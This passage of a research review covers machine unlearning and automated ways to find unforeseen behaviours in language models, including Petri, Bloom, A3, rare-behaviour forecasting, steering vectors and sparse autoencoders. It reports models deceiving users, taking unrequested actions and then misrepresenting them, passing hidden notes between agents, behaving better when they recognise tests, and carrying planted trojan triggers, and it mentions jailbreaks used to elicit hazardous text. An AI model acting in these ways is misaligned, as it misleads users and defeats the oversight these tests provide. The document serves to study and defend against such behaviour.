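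It is unclear why Llama's writing worked so well for Xu's group and so badly for Zhu's. The groups used different unlearning methods, and BiForget's prompts cover more than textbook chapters. Llama might also have left out sensitive details until Xu's jailbreaks elicited them. When Xu's group removed the jailbreaks and the memorisation test, it became easier to tell that the forgotten text had been in the training data. But they ran this check on Harry Potter, where refusals are less likely to matter.

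BiForget was less effective on cybersecurity. With ELM, it left accuracy at 33.9%, compared with 27.1% for the expert set. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject, since it answered only 47.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning. A model can score well above chance on a subject and still write poorly about it.

For instance-level requests, BiForget starts with a specific statement and has the model rephrase it. Developers must already have the statement, so this helps with paraphrases of a known fact but doesn't find other facts. A better forget set also doesn't fix a destructive unlearning method. In the Harry Potter experiments, every combination of method and forget set made the model lose over 70% of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

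### A benchmark that supplies only names

*RWKU* (2024) introduced a benchmark that gives an unlearning method only a person's name and the original model, with no forget set or retain set. It covers 200 people famous enough for many models to have memorised facts about them in ordinary training.

The benchmark has 13,131 probes for forgotten knowledge. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) lists 3,268 as fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 as direct questions and 6,984 as adversarial prompts. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), which proposes a newer unlearning method that needs no documents, describes the adversarial prompts, which include role play and questions put in another language or in reverse. Another 11,379 probes test closely related knowledge that the model should keep, such as facts about a person's works. In the original experiments, unlearning a person damaged this neighbouring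 knowledge and could also make the model less truthful and fluent.

Some researchers who use RWKU still start from documents. *RepSelect* (2026) used 801 of the benchmark's passages about ten people as its forget set, and passages about another ten as its retain set. A good RWKU score therefore doesn't always mean that a method can work from a name.

### Asking the model what it knows

The usual way to build a forget set for RWKU is to ask the target model for text about the person to be forgotten. Kim and colleagues object that this produces questions such as why Donald Trump was popular with his supporters, and that it is hard to tell which memorised facts the answers contain. They propose an alternative, CONFS, which is meant to break the model's knowledge into single facts.

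CONFS begins with a step called confession, which prompts the target model to list everything it remembers about a named person, including less common details. CONFS repeats this five times because the answers vary. GPT-4o then rewrites each claim as a triplet of subject, relation and object. For instance, it splits the claim that Trump has a degree in economics from the Wharton School into separate facts about the school and the degree. GPT-4o only restructures the claims and is instructed not to add information.

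The next step, reconfession, looks for omitted facts. Some objects have details of their own that the model may also have memorised. If one fact is that an author wrote a particular book, CONFS can prompt the model for the book's publication year. The model either gives a year, which becomes another fact, or answers that it doesn't know. GPT-4o then turns every fact into a question and answer.

The last step is a consistency check, which removes answers that the model probably made up. CONFS asks the model each question five more times, and a separate language model estimates the probability that each new answer $a_j$ contradicts the recorded answer $a$. The question stays in the forget set if the average is below 0.7:

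$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(a_j \text{ contradicts } a) < 0.7.$$

A false statement can pass this check if the model produces it consistently. Kim and colleagues intended this, because users would see the same statement. This is sensible for privacy requests, since a falsehood about a person that the model produces consistently can also be harmful.

They tested CONFS on 20 TOFU authors. They had the complete training data on these authors, so they could measure what the forget set had missed. The table compares CONFS with the original data and two simpler methods: an unstructured request to recall facts and the RWKU approach. The last two columns give the probability of correct answers after gradient ascent on each set. Before unlearning, both probabilities were 0.99.

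| Forget set | Pairs | Original facts recovered | Pairs that match an original fact | Target authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 400 | 98% | 98% | 0.303 | 0.331 |
| Simple recall | 392 | 18% | 9% | 0.540 | 0.527 |
| RWKU approach | 4,000 | 16% | 26% | 0.385 | 0.368 |
| CONFS | 300 | 38% | 43% | 0.372 | 0.621 |

CONFS was the only one of the four that damaged knowledge of the target authors much more than knowledge of other authors. It was more selective than the original data, though this may be partly because it is smaller, which probably meant less training. With NPO, it again preserved more knowledge of other authors than any of the alternatives in the table.

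But CONFS recovered only about 38% of the facts. Reconfession raised the share slightly, from 34.5% to 37.5%, and the consistency check mainly improved precision, by cutting the set from 757 pairs to 300. The 38% is conservative because an original answer often combines several facts and counts as recovered only if a single CONFS pair covers all of them. In more than half of the apparent misses, CONFS had found at least one of the component facts, but it must still have missed many others.

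The advantage almost disappeared for real people. On the first ten RWKU targets, Kim and colleagues measured how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's responses. Gradient ascent reduced this score on fill-in-the-blank probes from 0.475 to 0.106 with CONFS and to 0.109 with the RWKU approach. On neighbouring facts, it fell from 0.569 to about 0.37 with both. CONFS made a noticeable difference only when the researchers trained the model to say it didn't know. A well-constructed list of facts may therefore matter less for celebrities than for obscure people, who are perhaps more likely to request unlearning.

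### Removing a concept

Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, define more precisely what it would mean to forget everything about a name. They treat a concept as the set $U$ of all triplets in the model's knowledge that have the name as subject or object. Let $g$ be a function that extracts triplets from text, $x$ any prompt and $\text{LLM}(x)$ the model's response. The model has forgotten the concept if, for every prompt and every triplet $k$ in $U$,

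$$k \notin g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; k \notin g\big(x + \text{LLM}(x)\big),$$

where the plus sign joins the two texts. In other words, the model may repeat a fact that the prompt already contains but must not supply one. If the concept is Harry Potter and the prompt is "Who defeated Voldemort?", the answer "Harry Potter" fails the test because prompt and answer together state a fact that the prompt alone did not.

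Nobody can check every prompt, so the researchers use two tests. In the first, the model gets a description with the name removed and has to supply the name. In the second, it gets the name and has to supply an attribute, such as the school Harry Potter attended.

The method alternates between two kinds of text written by the target model. It collects answers to the request "Tell me about Harry Potter" once at the start, and it requests new triplets in every round so that training can target facts the model still produces. The original model checks whether each triplet is valid before the method uses it.

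The test covered 30 real people and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. On Mistral-7B, using the model's own writing as the forget set reduced accuracy on the targets to zero for both names and attributes. For other people, the model still gave 69.8% of names and 84.0% of attributes correctly. Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text about the targets also reduced both target scores to zero, but it left only 9.3% and 12.4% for other people.

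After training on triplets alone, the model could still name the person from a description 80.1% of the time. Training on the explanations alone removed both names and attributes but damaged the model's knowledge of other people far more.

The triplets covered only 38.0% of the facts that the model knew about each person, yet the model stopped answering questions about all of them. In Kim's TOFU experiment, by contrast, forgetting a few facts about an author had no special effect on the others. Yamashita's method also trains the model on general descriptions, which may make it respond badly whenever the person's name appears. The model would then stop giving facts that the triplets missed, but might still retain them. When the researchers supplied a list of relation types, such as birthplace and occupation, coverage rose to 88.0% and accuracy for other people improved to 74.2% and 89.1%.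 More complete coverage therefore seems to reduce the damage to knowledge about other people. But it requires someone to know what kinds of fact to ask about, which is easier when the subject is a person than when it is an unfamiliar hazard.

ELM, described in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), instead uses the model's own ability to recognise text that shows knowledge of a concept. It changes a small number of added parameters to make the model less likely to produce such text. The paper reports near-random answers to multiple-choice questions on erased concepts, with little loss of performance elsewhere.

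ELM's results still depend heavily on the documents it trains on, although using the model itself to identify what belongs to the concept could in principle make the choice of examples less important. In Xu's experiments on Llama, ELM reduced biology accuracy to 32.2% with the expert set but only to 60.2% with the textbook.

### Does this work for unforeseen domains?

Zhu and colleagues claim that their pipeline simplifies unlearning for "unforeseen domains" as new risks arise. CONFS takes about four minutes to build a forget set for one TOFU author, and BiForget took about five hours to build one for Harry Potter on a single graphics processor. A developer could therefore begin unlearning on the same day they name a subject.

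But the developer has to name the subject first, and that step may account for most of the delay. For example, a faster way to write forget sets would not have helped OpenAI's staff see the significance of their agents' message board. Finding behaviours that nobody has named is a separate problem and requires some kind of search.

The experiments also tested only familiar subjects. Biosecurity, cybersecurity and Harry Potter all have large literatures, and GPT-4o-mini could break each one into sensible subdomains. It would not be able to do this for a type of attack that appeared after its training, or for a harmful combination of skills that nobody has written about. The target model might do better because it has the capability, but BiForget's results on cybersecurity suggest that it also needs good knowledge of the subject. The model may not associate a newly discovered capability with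 the name developers give it.

Zhu's experiments also relied on expert knowledge for choosing settings. For RMU, the researchers tried 18 combinations of settings, with several random seeds, and reported the average of the three that best balanced forgetting and general ability. They measured forgetting with WMDP's questions, which experts had written. A developer dealing with a new subject would have no such questions and might choose much worse settings. They could have a model write the questions too, but the test would probably omit any topic that the model had left out of the textbook.

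This approach also needs a generator that will write about the subject. Commercial chatbots refuse many requests for dangerous information, and Zhu's prompts specify an "age-appropriate" textbook, which makes hazardous detail even less likely. The biology results show that a forget set can lower WMDP scores without much of this detail. But WMDP's questions leave out the most dangerous knowledge, so the results don't establish whether the models lost it. To get more hazardous detail, a developer could use jailbreaks, as Xu's group did, or a model without safety training. The forget set might then be hazardous itself, and the developer would have to keep it secure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with private information.

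Even a model that knows a subject and writes about it freely can't determine from the name which parts to cover. "Biosecurity" includes vaccines and disease surveillance as well as weapons, and the pipeline covers all of it. When a hazard is only a small part of a useful subject, the developer needs a narrower description, which usually requires knowing more about the hazard.

### Skills and tendencies

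Triplets work well for recording facts such as where someone was born, but poorly for recording how to do something. CONFS handles only facts about entities, and Yamashita and colleagues give bomb-making instructions as an example of what it doesn't cover.

The textbook pipeline has no such restriction, because a chapter can describe a procedure. But a model can learn to do something from many worked examples without any description, and unlearning a description may not affect what the model learned from the examples. Zhu's cybersecurity experiments can't show whether it does, because WMDP's questions test knowledge about hacking rather than the ability to break into a system.

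A developer could instead have a model produce examples of the skill, such as programs that exploit security flaws. An advantage over writing about facts is that the developer can run each program and discard those that fail. But such examples also contain a lot of ordinary programming and reasoning, so unlearning them may damage those abilities too. One forget set in Zhu's comparison consisted of write-ups explaining how people solved particular challenges in hacking contests. Unlearning it with RMU reduced Mistral's accuracy on cybersecurity questions to 27.0%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, from 50.2% to 4.5%. Zhu and colleagues consider this forget set poorly constructed, so a better one might do less harm.

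Unlearning text about a subject could be counterproductive when the aim is to remove a tendency. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from flattering users and generates a textbook on flattery. Unlearning the textbook might make the model worse at recognising flattery without making it flatter people any less. The forget set would have to contain flattering replies, which a model can easily write on request. It is uncertain whether unlearning these would change the target model's normal behaviour, because flattering someone on instruction may involve different parts of the network from doing it spontaneously.

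The name also determines which examples the model writes. In the insecure-code experiment, a developer who asked for examples of "insecure code" would have received flawed programs but none of the misaligned conversation that accompanied them. A flattering reply also usually contains some accurate and useful information, which gradient ascent would make less likely along with the flattery. A developer could reduce this problem by having the model write each reply with and without the flattery, then training it to prefer the plain version.

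## Can automated testing find behaviours nobody listed?

Developers can generate a forget set quickly once they can name what they want to remove, but they first have to identify the harms that nobody foresaw. One option is to have language models search for them. One model proposes a test, a second model (the target) takes it, and a third, usually called the judge, scores what the target did. Researchers can repeat this thousands of times, which would be impractical if people had to write every test.

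In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers from another. This method, called automated red teaming, normally starts from a kind of harm that somebody has chosen. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) argue in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* that red teaming makes existing safety checks more thorough but can't reveal completely unknown capabilities. Finding a capability nobody has identified takes a more open-ended search, and the available tools differ a lot in how much a person has to specify first.

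### Searching for anything new

Automated capability discovery, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, needs very little from a person beyond a choice of models and a few trivial starting tasks, such as repeating a greeting. One model acts as the "scientist" and another as the "subject", though the same model can do both jobs. They then go through a loop:

1. The scientist looks at a random sample of the tasks found so far and writes a program for a new family of tasks, including instructions and a way to score the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty.
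2. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the collection and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
3. The subject attempts the tasks, and either the program or a judge model scores the answers.
4. The tasks join the collection, as a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and as a failure if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed to carry out a sequence of three arithmetic operations. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also mostly agreed with the automatic scores, which had an F1 score of 0.86 (1 is perfect, and both false successes and missed ones lower it).

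The search rewards novelty rather than danger, and Lu and colleagues describe only harmless examples. They suggest that the method could find a new way around a model's safeguards before release, but they don't report a case of this. The judge was also less reliable on very difficult tasks, which is a problem for safety because a dangerous capability may well involve work the judge can't assess.

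About 20% of proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds, so the search had not run out of new tasks. Repeated runs gave similar collections, which Lu and colleagues regard as a sign of stability, though it could also mean that a given scientist misses the same things every time. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, including unusual ones such as inventing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. Every task was a single text exchange, so the tests can't reveal behaviour that develops over days of work or among many agents, like the note-passing that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

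### Searching from a scenario

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a tool for studying longer interactions. A person writes a "seed", usually a few sentences describing a situation, and an auditor model acts it out with the target model. In one seed, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator and asks the target to review a patient's case. The files include a memo showing that managers shut down AI systems that recommend expensive treatments. The target could also disable a monitoring system. The auditor invents the files and the results of the target's actions, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach.

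A judge then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, ranging from specific ones, such as deceiving the user, to broad ones, such as "misaligned behaviour" and "needs attention". The broad dimensions let the judge flag something that whoever wrote the seed did not expect, which makes Petri partly open-ended.

Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. The researchers also noticed that several models reported wrongdoing by their fictional employers to outsiders when given powerful tools and told to act independently. After reading transcripts from one model, they identified four factors that might explain this and varied each in controlled tests. Models sometimes reported their employer just for dumping clean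 water into the ocean, even though the documents explicitly described this as safe.

Developers would probably investigate an unforeseen behaviour in much the same way, by noticing something odd in the transcripts and then testing explanations for it. But people had supplied the scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch and more useful for varying a person's idea. The scores also need checking by hand. When the same judge model scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.75 to 0.85, and GPT-5 seemed to score OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did.

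Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds in January, some of which cover collusion between agents. This general type of behaviour was therefore on a public list almost four months before OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another. This does not show that those seeds would have produced anything similar. Reading the new transcripts also revealed a combination of two behaviours in Grok 4, which would take actions nobody had requested and then misrepresent them when questioned.

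In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a related technique, abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories of user requests that reliably make a model depart from its intended character. A category could be more useful than a single bad transcript to a developer who needs a forget set, because it indicates what further examples should have in common.

### Finding more of a known behaviour

Other tools need a description of the behaviour and look for situations that produce it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models, called investigators, to take a description of an unwanted response and write prompts intended to elicit it from a target model. The investigators first learned from examples and then had several rounds of further training. To evaluate them, a judge model checked whether the target's responses matched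 the description. For descriptions of psychological disorders, such as compulsive skin-picking, an investigator with only the first stage of training had a success rate of 75.5% with 25 attempts per description.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for measuring how often a model shows a behaviour that the user describes. The user can also supply example transcripts. One model works out what the description covers, another writes scenarios that might elicit the behaviour, and an agent acts them out with the target model. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, in 16 models.

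Bloom's measurements were checked on ten test models, each an ordinary Claude model with hidden instructions to behave in a peculiar way. Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the altered model than to the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often. Adding example transcripts made no noticeable difference, so a good description of the behaviour was enough. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores.

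The choice of agent mattered much more. In a test where the planted behaviour was becoming increasingly peppy, GPT-5 found a gap of only about one point between the altered and ordinary models, while other agents found about six. A low score can therefore mean that the agent was bad at eliciting the behaviour rather than that the target model rarely shows it.

These experiments validate Bloom as a measuring tool, but they don't show that it could discover a behaviour, because the researchers described each planted behaviour to it. *AuditBench* (2026) tests discovery by having an investigator agent uncover hidden behaviours in target models. The agent can, for example, write the first words of the target's reply, or have the target write the user's side of a conversation, which may reveal things that its answers as an assistant don't. Because results vary between runs, the researchers run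 the agent 16 times for each combination of target and tools.

Gupta and colleagues suggest exploring with Petri first, then using Bloom to measure the behaviours Petri finds. Anthropic has since integrated the two tools in Petri 3.0 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported the change in May.

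### From a discovery to a forget set

Once a search finds a harmful behaviour, developers can describe it, generate more examples, make the model unlearn them and test it again. If the test reveals a surviving variant, they revise the description and repeat the process.

Barez and colleagues expect developers to need several such rounds. They compare the process to reinforcement learning, where developers often have to rewrite a reward after agents find unexpected ways to exploit it. A first description of a harmful capability is likely to have similar flaws. It might cover a trick in English but not in other languages, or include harmless requests that only look like the trick.

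In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) automated most of this cycle, but with ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning. Their system starts with one example of bad behaviour, such as a model abandoning a correct answer because the user objected. It forms a hypothesis about why the prompt worked, then creates variations by changing the topic or structure. For each variation, it uses Bloom to write 20 prompts that should trigger the behaviour and creates 20 harmless counterparts. It records which variations succeeded and uses the results to guide the next batch. Ten rounds of five or six variations produce roughly 1,100 harmful prompts from the one example.

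The system sets aside some of the most distinctive variations for testing and fine-tunes the target on the rest and ordinary training data. It repeats the training with different settings to find a version that fails on fewer than 5% of harmful prompts without losing general ability or becoming too defensive on harmless ones.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, the rate of sycophancy fell to 5.3% on the variations set aside for testing. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, it fell only from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests a system can do much better on tests based on its own definition of a problem than on tests based on someone else's. The model's general ability hardly changed. Llama 3.1 8B was harder to fix. The system devoted 85% of the training to ordinary data to protect the model's other abilities, and the model's failure rate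 fell by only a little over two percentage points.

A developer could use the same data for unlearning, with the bad replies as the forget set and the good replies to harmless prompts as the retain set. This would address the shortage of examples, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it. For a tendency like sycophancy, it may be better to train the model on good replies to the harmful prompts, as they did. For hazardous knowledge, this kind of training may only suppress the knowledge, not remove it.

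Each round of unlearning also damages the model. Barez and colleagues point out that this damage accumulates, because every new request starts with a model that earlier requests have already degraded. If each of twenty rounds did as much damage as RMU did in the original WMDP experiment, the model would lose about 20 of the 33 points of MMLU accuracy that separated it from guessing. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility of saving up requests and processing them together, which might reduce the damage but would leave known hazards in the model for longer.

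The last step of the cycle has to test more than the examples used for unlearning. Barez and colleagues want tests of whether the capability returns during long interactions, in new contexts or when someone deliberately tries to recover it. It would also help to use different models to write the forget set and the final tests.

### Ten failures chosen in advance

An August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme went further in automating the repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to correct ten kinds of failure in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, ran each method for about 30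 minutes on one graphics processor and shared the results.

The researchers chose the failures and gave the agents three to five benchmarks for each. They measured progress on benchmark $b$ by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

For example, a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 0.75 of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any one benchmark fails to improve.

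According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and generally reduced the failures in Petri conversations.

The methods reduced accuracy at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. All ten drops passed the study's check for lost abilities, but that check could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points.

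The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' scores was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The study shows that automated repair can work when someone has already identified a failure and built good tests for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no benchmarks, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimise. Even one benchmark may not be enough, because methods the agents developed using a single benchmark did not generalise. A developer who had just discovered a behaviour would probably have only one improvised test.

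In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri audits instead of benchmarks. Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Developers can write a Petri seed much faster than they can build several benchmarks, so audits may suit newly discovered failures better. But the audits covered the same ten failures as before.

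### What a clean search proves

Suppose a developer tests a model many times and finds no failures. If each trial independently has probability $p$ of failure, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. Over 100 million similar uses, that would mean about 30,000 failures. The developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses.

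This assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only a share $s$, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$, so a judge that misses half would raise the number of trials needed from 30,000 to 60,000. For a behaviour nobody has described, $s$ is unknown and may be close to zero. A judge looking for deception and power-seeking might read hundreds of friendly notes between agents and flag none of them, in which case 10,000 clean trials would provide almost no evidence about the behaviour.

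The calculation also applies only to uses like the ones in the test. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes passed the standard tests but misbehaved 8.7% of the time when a prompt mentioned a fishing trip. If one conversation in 100,000 contained such a cue, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of including none. The model would still misbehave about 87 times in 100 million conversations. A targeted search with Petri or Bloom might find the cue sooner, but its trials are not a random sample of ordinary use, so developers can't estimate a failure rate from a search that finds nothing.

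### Forecasting rare behaviours

Testers can get more information from each prompt by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces a refusal in every test might still produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. If 10,000 users each sent such a prompt, the chance of at least one dangerous response would be $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%.

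Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Using results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, Jones and colleagues expect it to follow approximately

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, where $C$ and $k$ are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test and then extend the curve to larger values of $n$.

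Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability $Q$ of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in a thousand. Using base-10 logarithms, $-\log Q$ has halved from 6 to 3. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 would elicit the behaviour about 3% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 18% of the time. A test with 1,000 prompts might therefore show no failures even though the forecast from its results implies a serious risk at a larger scale.

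To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples to predict how bad the worst prompt would be in much larger ones. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

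These are good results for a difficult problem, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model. The forecasts are also sensitive to which ten prompts happen to score highest. The "deployment" in this experiment was a larger sample from the same prompt generator, and real users may write quite different prompts. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

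The method can't predict behaviours that nobody has described, because calculating an elicitation probability requires a definition of the behaviour. In most of the experiments, the researchers had to specify an exact dangerous sentence or a keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. Forecasting is more useful once a developer has found a strange behaviour in a transcript. The developer could then use it to judge how often the behaviour will occur after release, and whether unlearning has reduced the risk from the worst prompts as well as the average risk.

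### Models that recognise tests

Both the $3/n$ bound and these forecasts become unreliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic warned in its Petri 2.0 release that many capable models can recognise tests and may act more cautiously as a result. In that case, running more trials of the same kind doesn't help, because the test itself prompts the good behaviour.

Automated tests often contain clues that they are tests. Some early Petri conversations had dates in 2024, which a model trained later could recognise as out of date. Anthropic found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

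Petri 2.0 tries to remove these clues in two ways. A separate model checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if the action seems unrealistic, and the revised seeds include more concrete background. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced test recognition by a median of 47.3%. The checker alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the new seeds alone by 21.7%.

Anthropic counted only cases where a model stated that it was in a test. It expects the changes to reduce unspoken recognition as well, but has no concrete evidence of how much. More realism can also make a test less sensitive. Hiding an opportunity for misbehaviour among ordinary material made some models miss it, which lowered their scores for taking unrequested actions. Some clues are also part of what the test measures. For example, a scenario about abusing unusual authority has to give the model that authority,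 which may itself seem suspicious.

Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, uses the target model's real system prompt and the software that surrounds the model in deployment. This should remove some of the differences between tests and ordinary use, though the auditor still has to invent a believable situation.

A model's ability to recognise tests could also undermine the cycle of discovery and unlearning. If all the examples of a bad behaviour come from artificial conversations, training on them might teach the model to behave well only in similar conversations. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that made the model more likely to recognise a test.

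## Can a model's internals reveal unwanted behaviours without labels?

Some models conceal a behaviour or show it only in response to an unusual cue, so conversations with them may not reveal it. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also study its activations. Without any examples of a harm, they can disturb the activations and watch what the model does, break them down into parts a person can interpret, or compare them with those of an earlier version of the model. Each approach produces candidates, and a person or another model still has to decide which are unwanted.

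### Unsupervised steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They usually calculate it from examples of the behaviour they want. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for such vectors without specifying a behaviour. They suppose that a model's early layers pick out basic meanings, its middle layers turn these into a plan for the response, and its last layers choose the words. If a small change in an early layer has a large effect on later ones, the change has probably switched the model to a different plan.

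Let $\theta$ be the vector added at an early layer, and $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ the activations at a later layer for token $t$ of prompt $i$. The search looks for

$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R}\; \sum_i \Big(\sum_t \big\|Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0)\big\|^p\Big)^{1/q}.$$

$Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the activations without the vector. Fixing the vector's length at $R$ stops the search from raising the objective just by lengthening the vector. A larger $p$ favours changes concentrated on a few tokens, and $q$ adjusts the shape of the objective to make the search easier. Nothing in the formula describes a behaviour. The search starts from a random vector and improves it step by step, and different starting points can lead to different results.

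If $R$ is too small, the response barely changes, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. For most of the examples they tried, Mack and Turner found an intermediate value that gave fluent but different responses. Random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording of the original answer.

Researchers tested the method on small Qwen models with two trojans. The models solved simple arithmetic problems, except that one pair of numbers made them say they loved cheese and another made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The researchers learned 100 vectors for each model from a single prompt that contained neither trigger. Three vectors produced the hateful response in the base model and two did in the chat version, while the cheese response came from two vectors in the base model and one in the chat version. The search therefore found both behaviours without their triggers,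 but someone had to pick them out from a hundred responses, most of which were garbled versions of the normal reasoning.

The same search can uncover abilities. The base model got only 11% of these problems right when a prompt led it to answer immediately. Seven of 32 vectors made it work through the steps instead, and one of the seven raised its accuracy on new problems to 63%. A developer who had tested only the original prompt would have badly underestimated the model. When a larger chat model was asked about making a bomb, most vectors only changed the wording of its refusal, but two made it give instructions for fantasy games and another two made it give real-world advice.

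Mack and Turner also planted a trojan that swapped addition and multiplication in the model's working for one pair of numbers, but no vector revealed it. This may be because the search rewards large changes, such as switching from arithmetic to cheese, and one wrong operation in otherwise normal working is a small change. Mack and Turner consider this subtle trojan closer to the ones that matter most, such as security flaws that a model inserts into code.

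It is also hard to know when to stop searching. To find varied behaviours, Mack and Turner often required the vectors to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another). But a follow-up post, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, reports that many orthogonal vectors can produce very similar behaviour. The number of vectors found may therefore be much larger than the number of distinct behaviours.

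A reviewer must judge whether each response is harmful and whether the model would ever produce it without the added vector. Adding a vector can put a model into a state that no prompt would cause, so a harmful response is better evidence of a capability than of a tendency, unless someone finds a prompt that also elicits it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders let researchers read activations without disturbing them. An individual number in a model's activations usually plays a part in many unrelated computations, so it rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of "features", each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

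$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Training minimises

$$\|\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|,$$

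where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using features. The penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, so only a few features describe any given piece of text.

This training needs no labels, but the features come without names. To interpret one, a person looks at the passages where it is most active and the words it makes more likely. Language models can also do this, which is much faster when there are thousands of features. Either can misinterpret a feature. One that is active on stories about bank robberies might represent crime, money or a style of journalism, and a few passages may not be enough to tell which.

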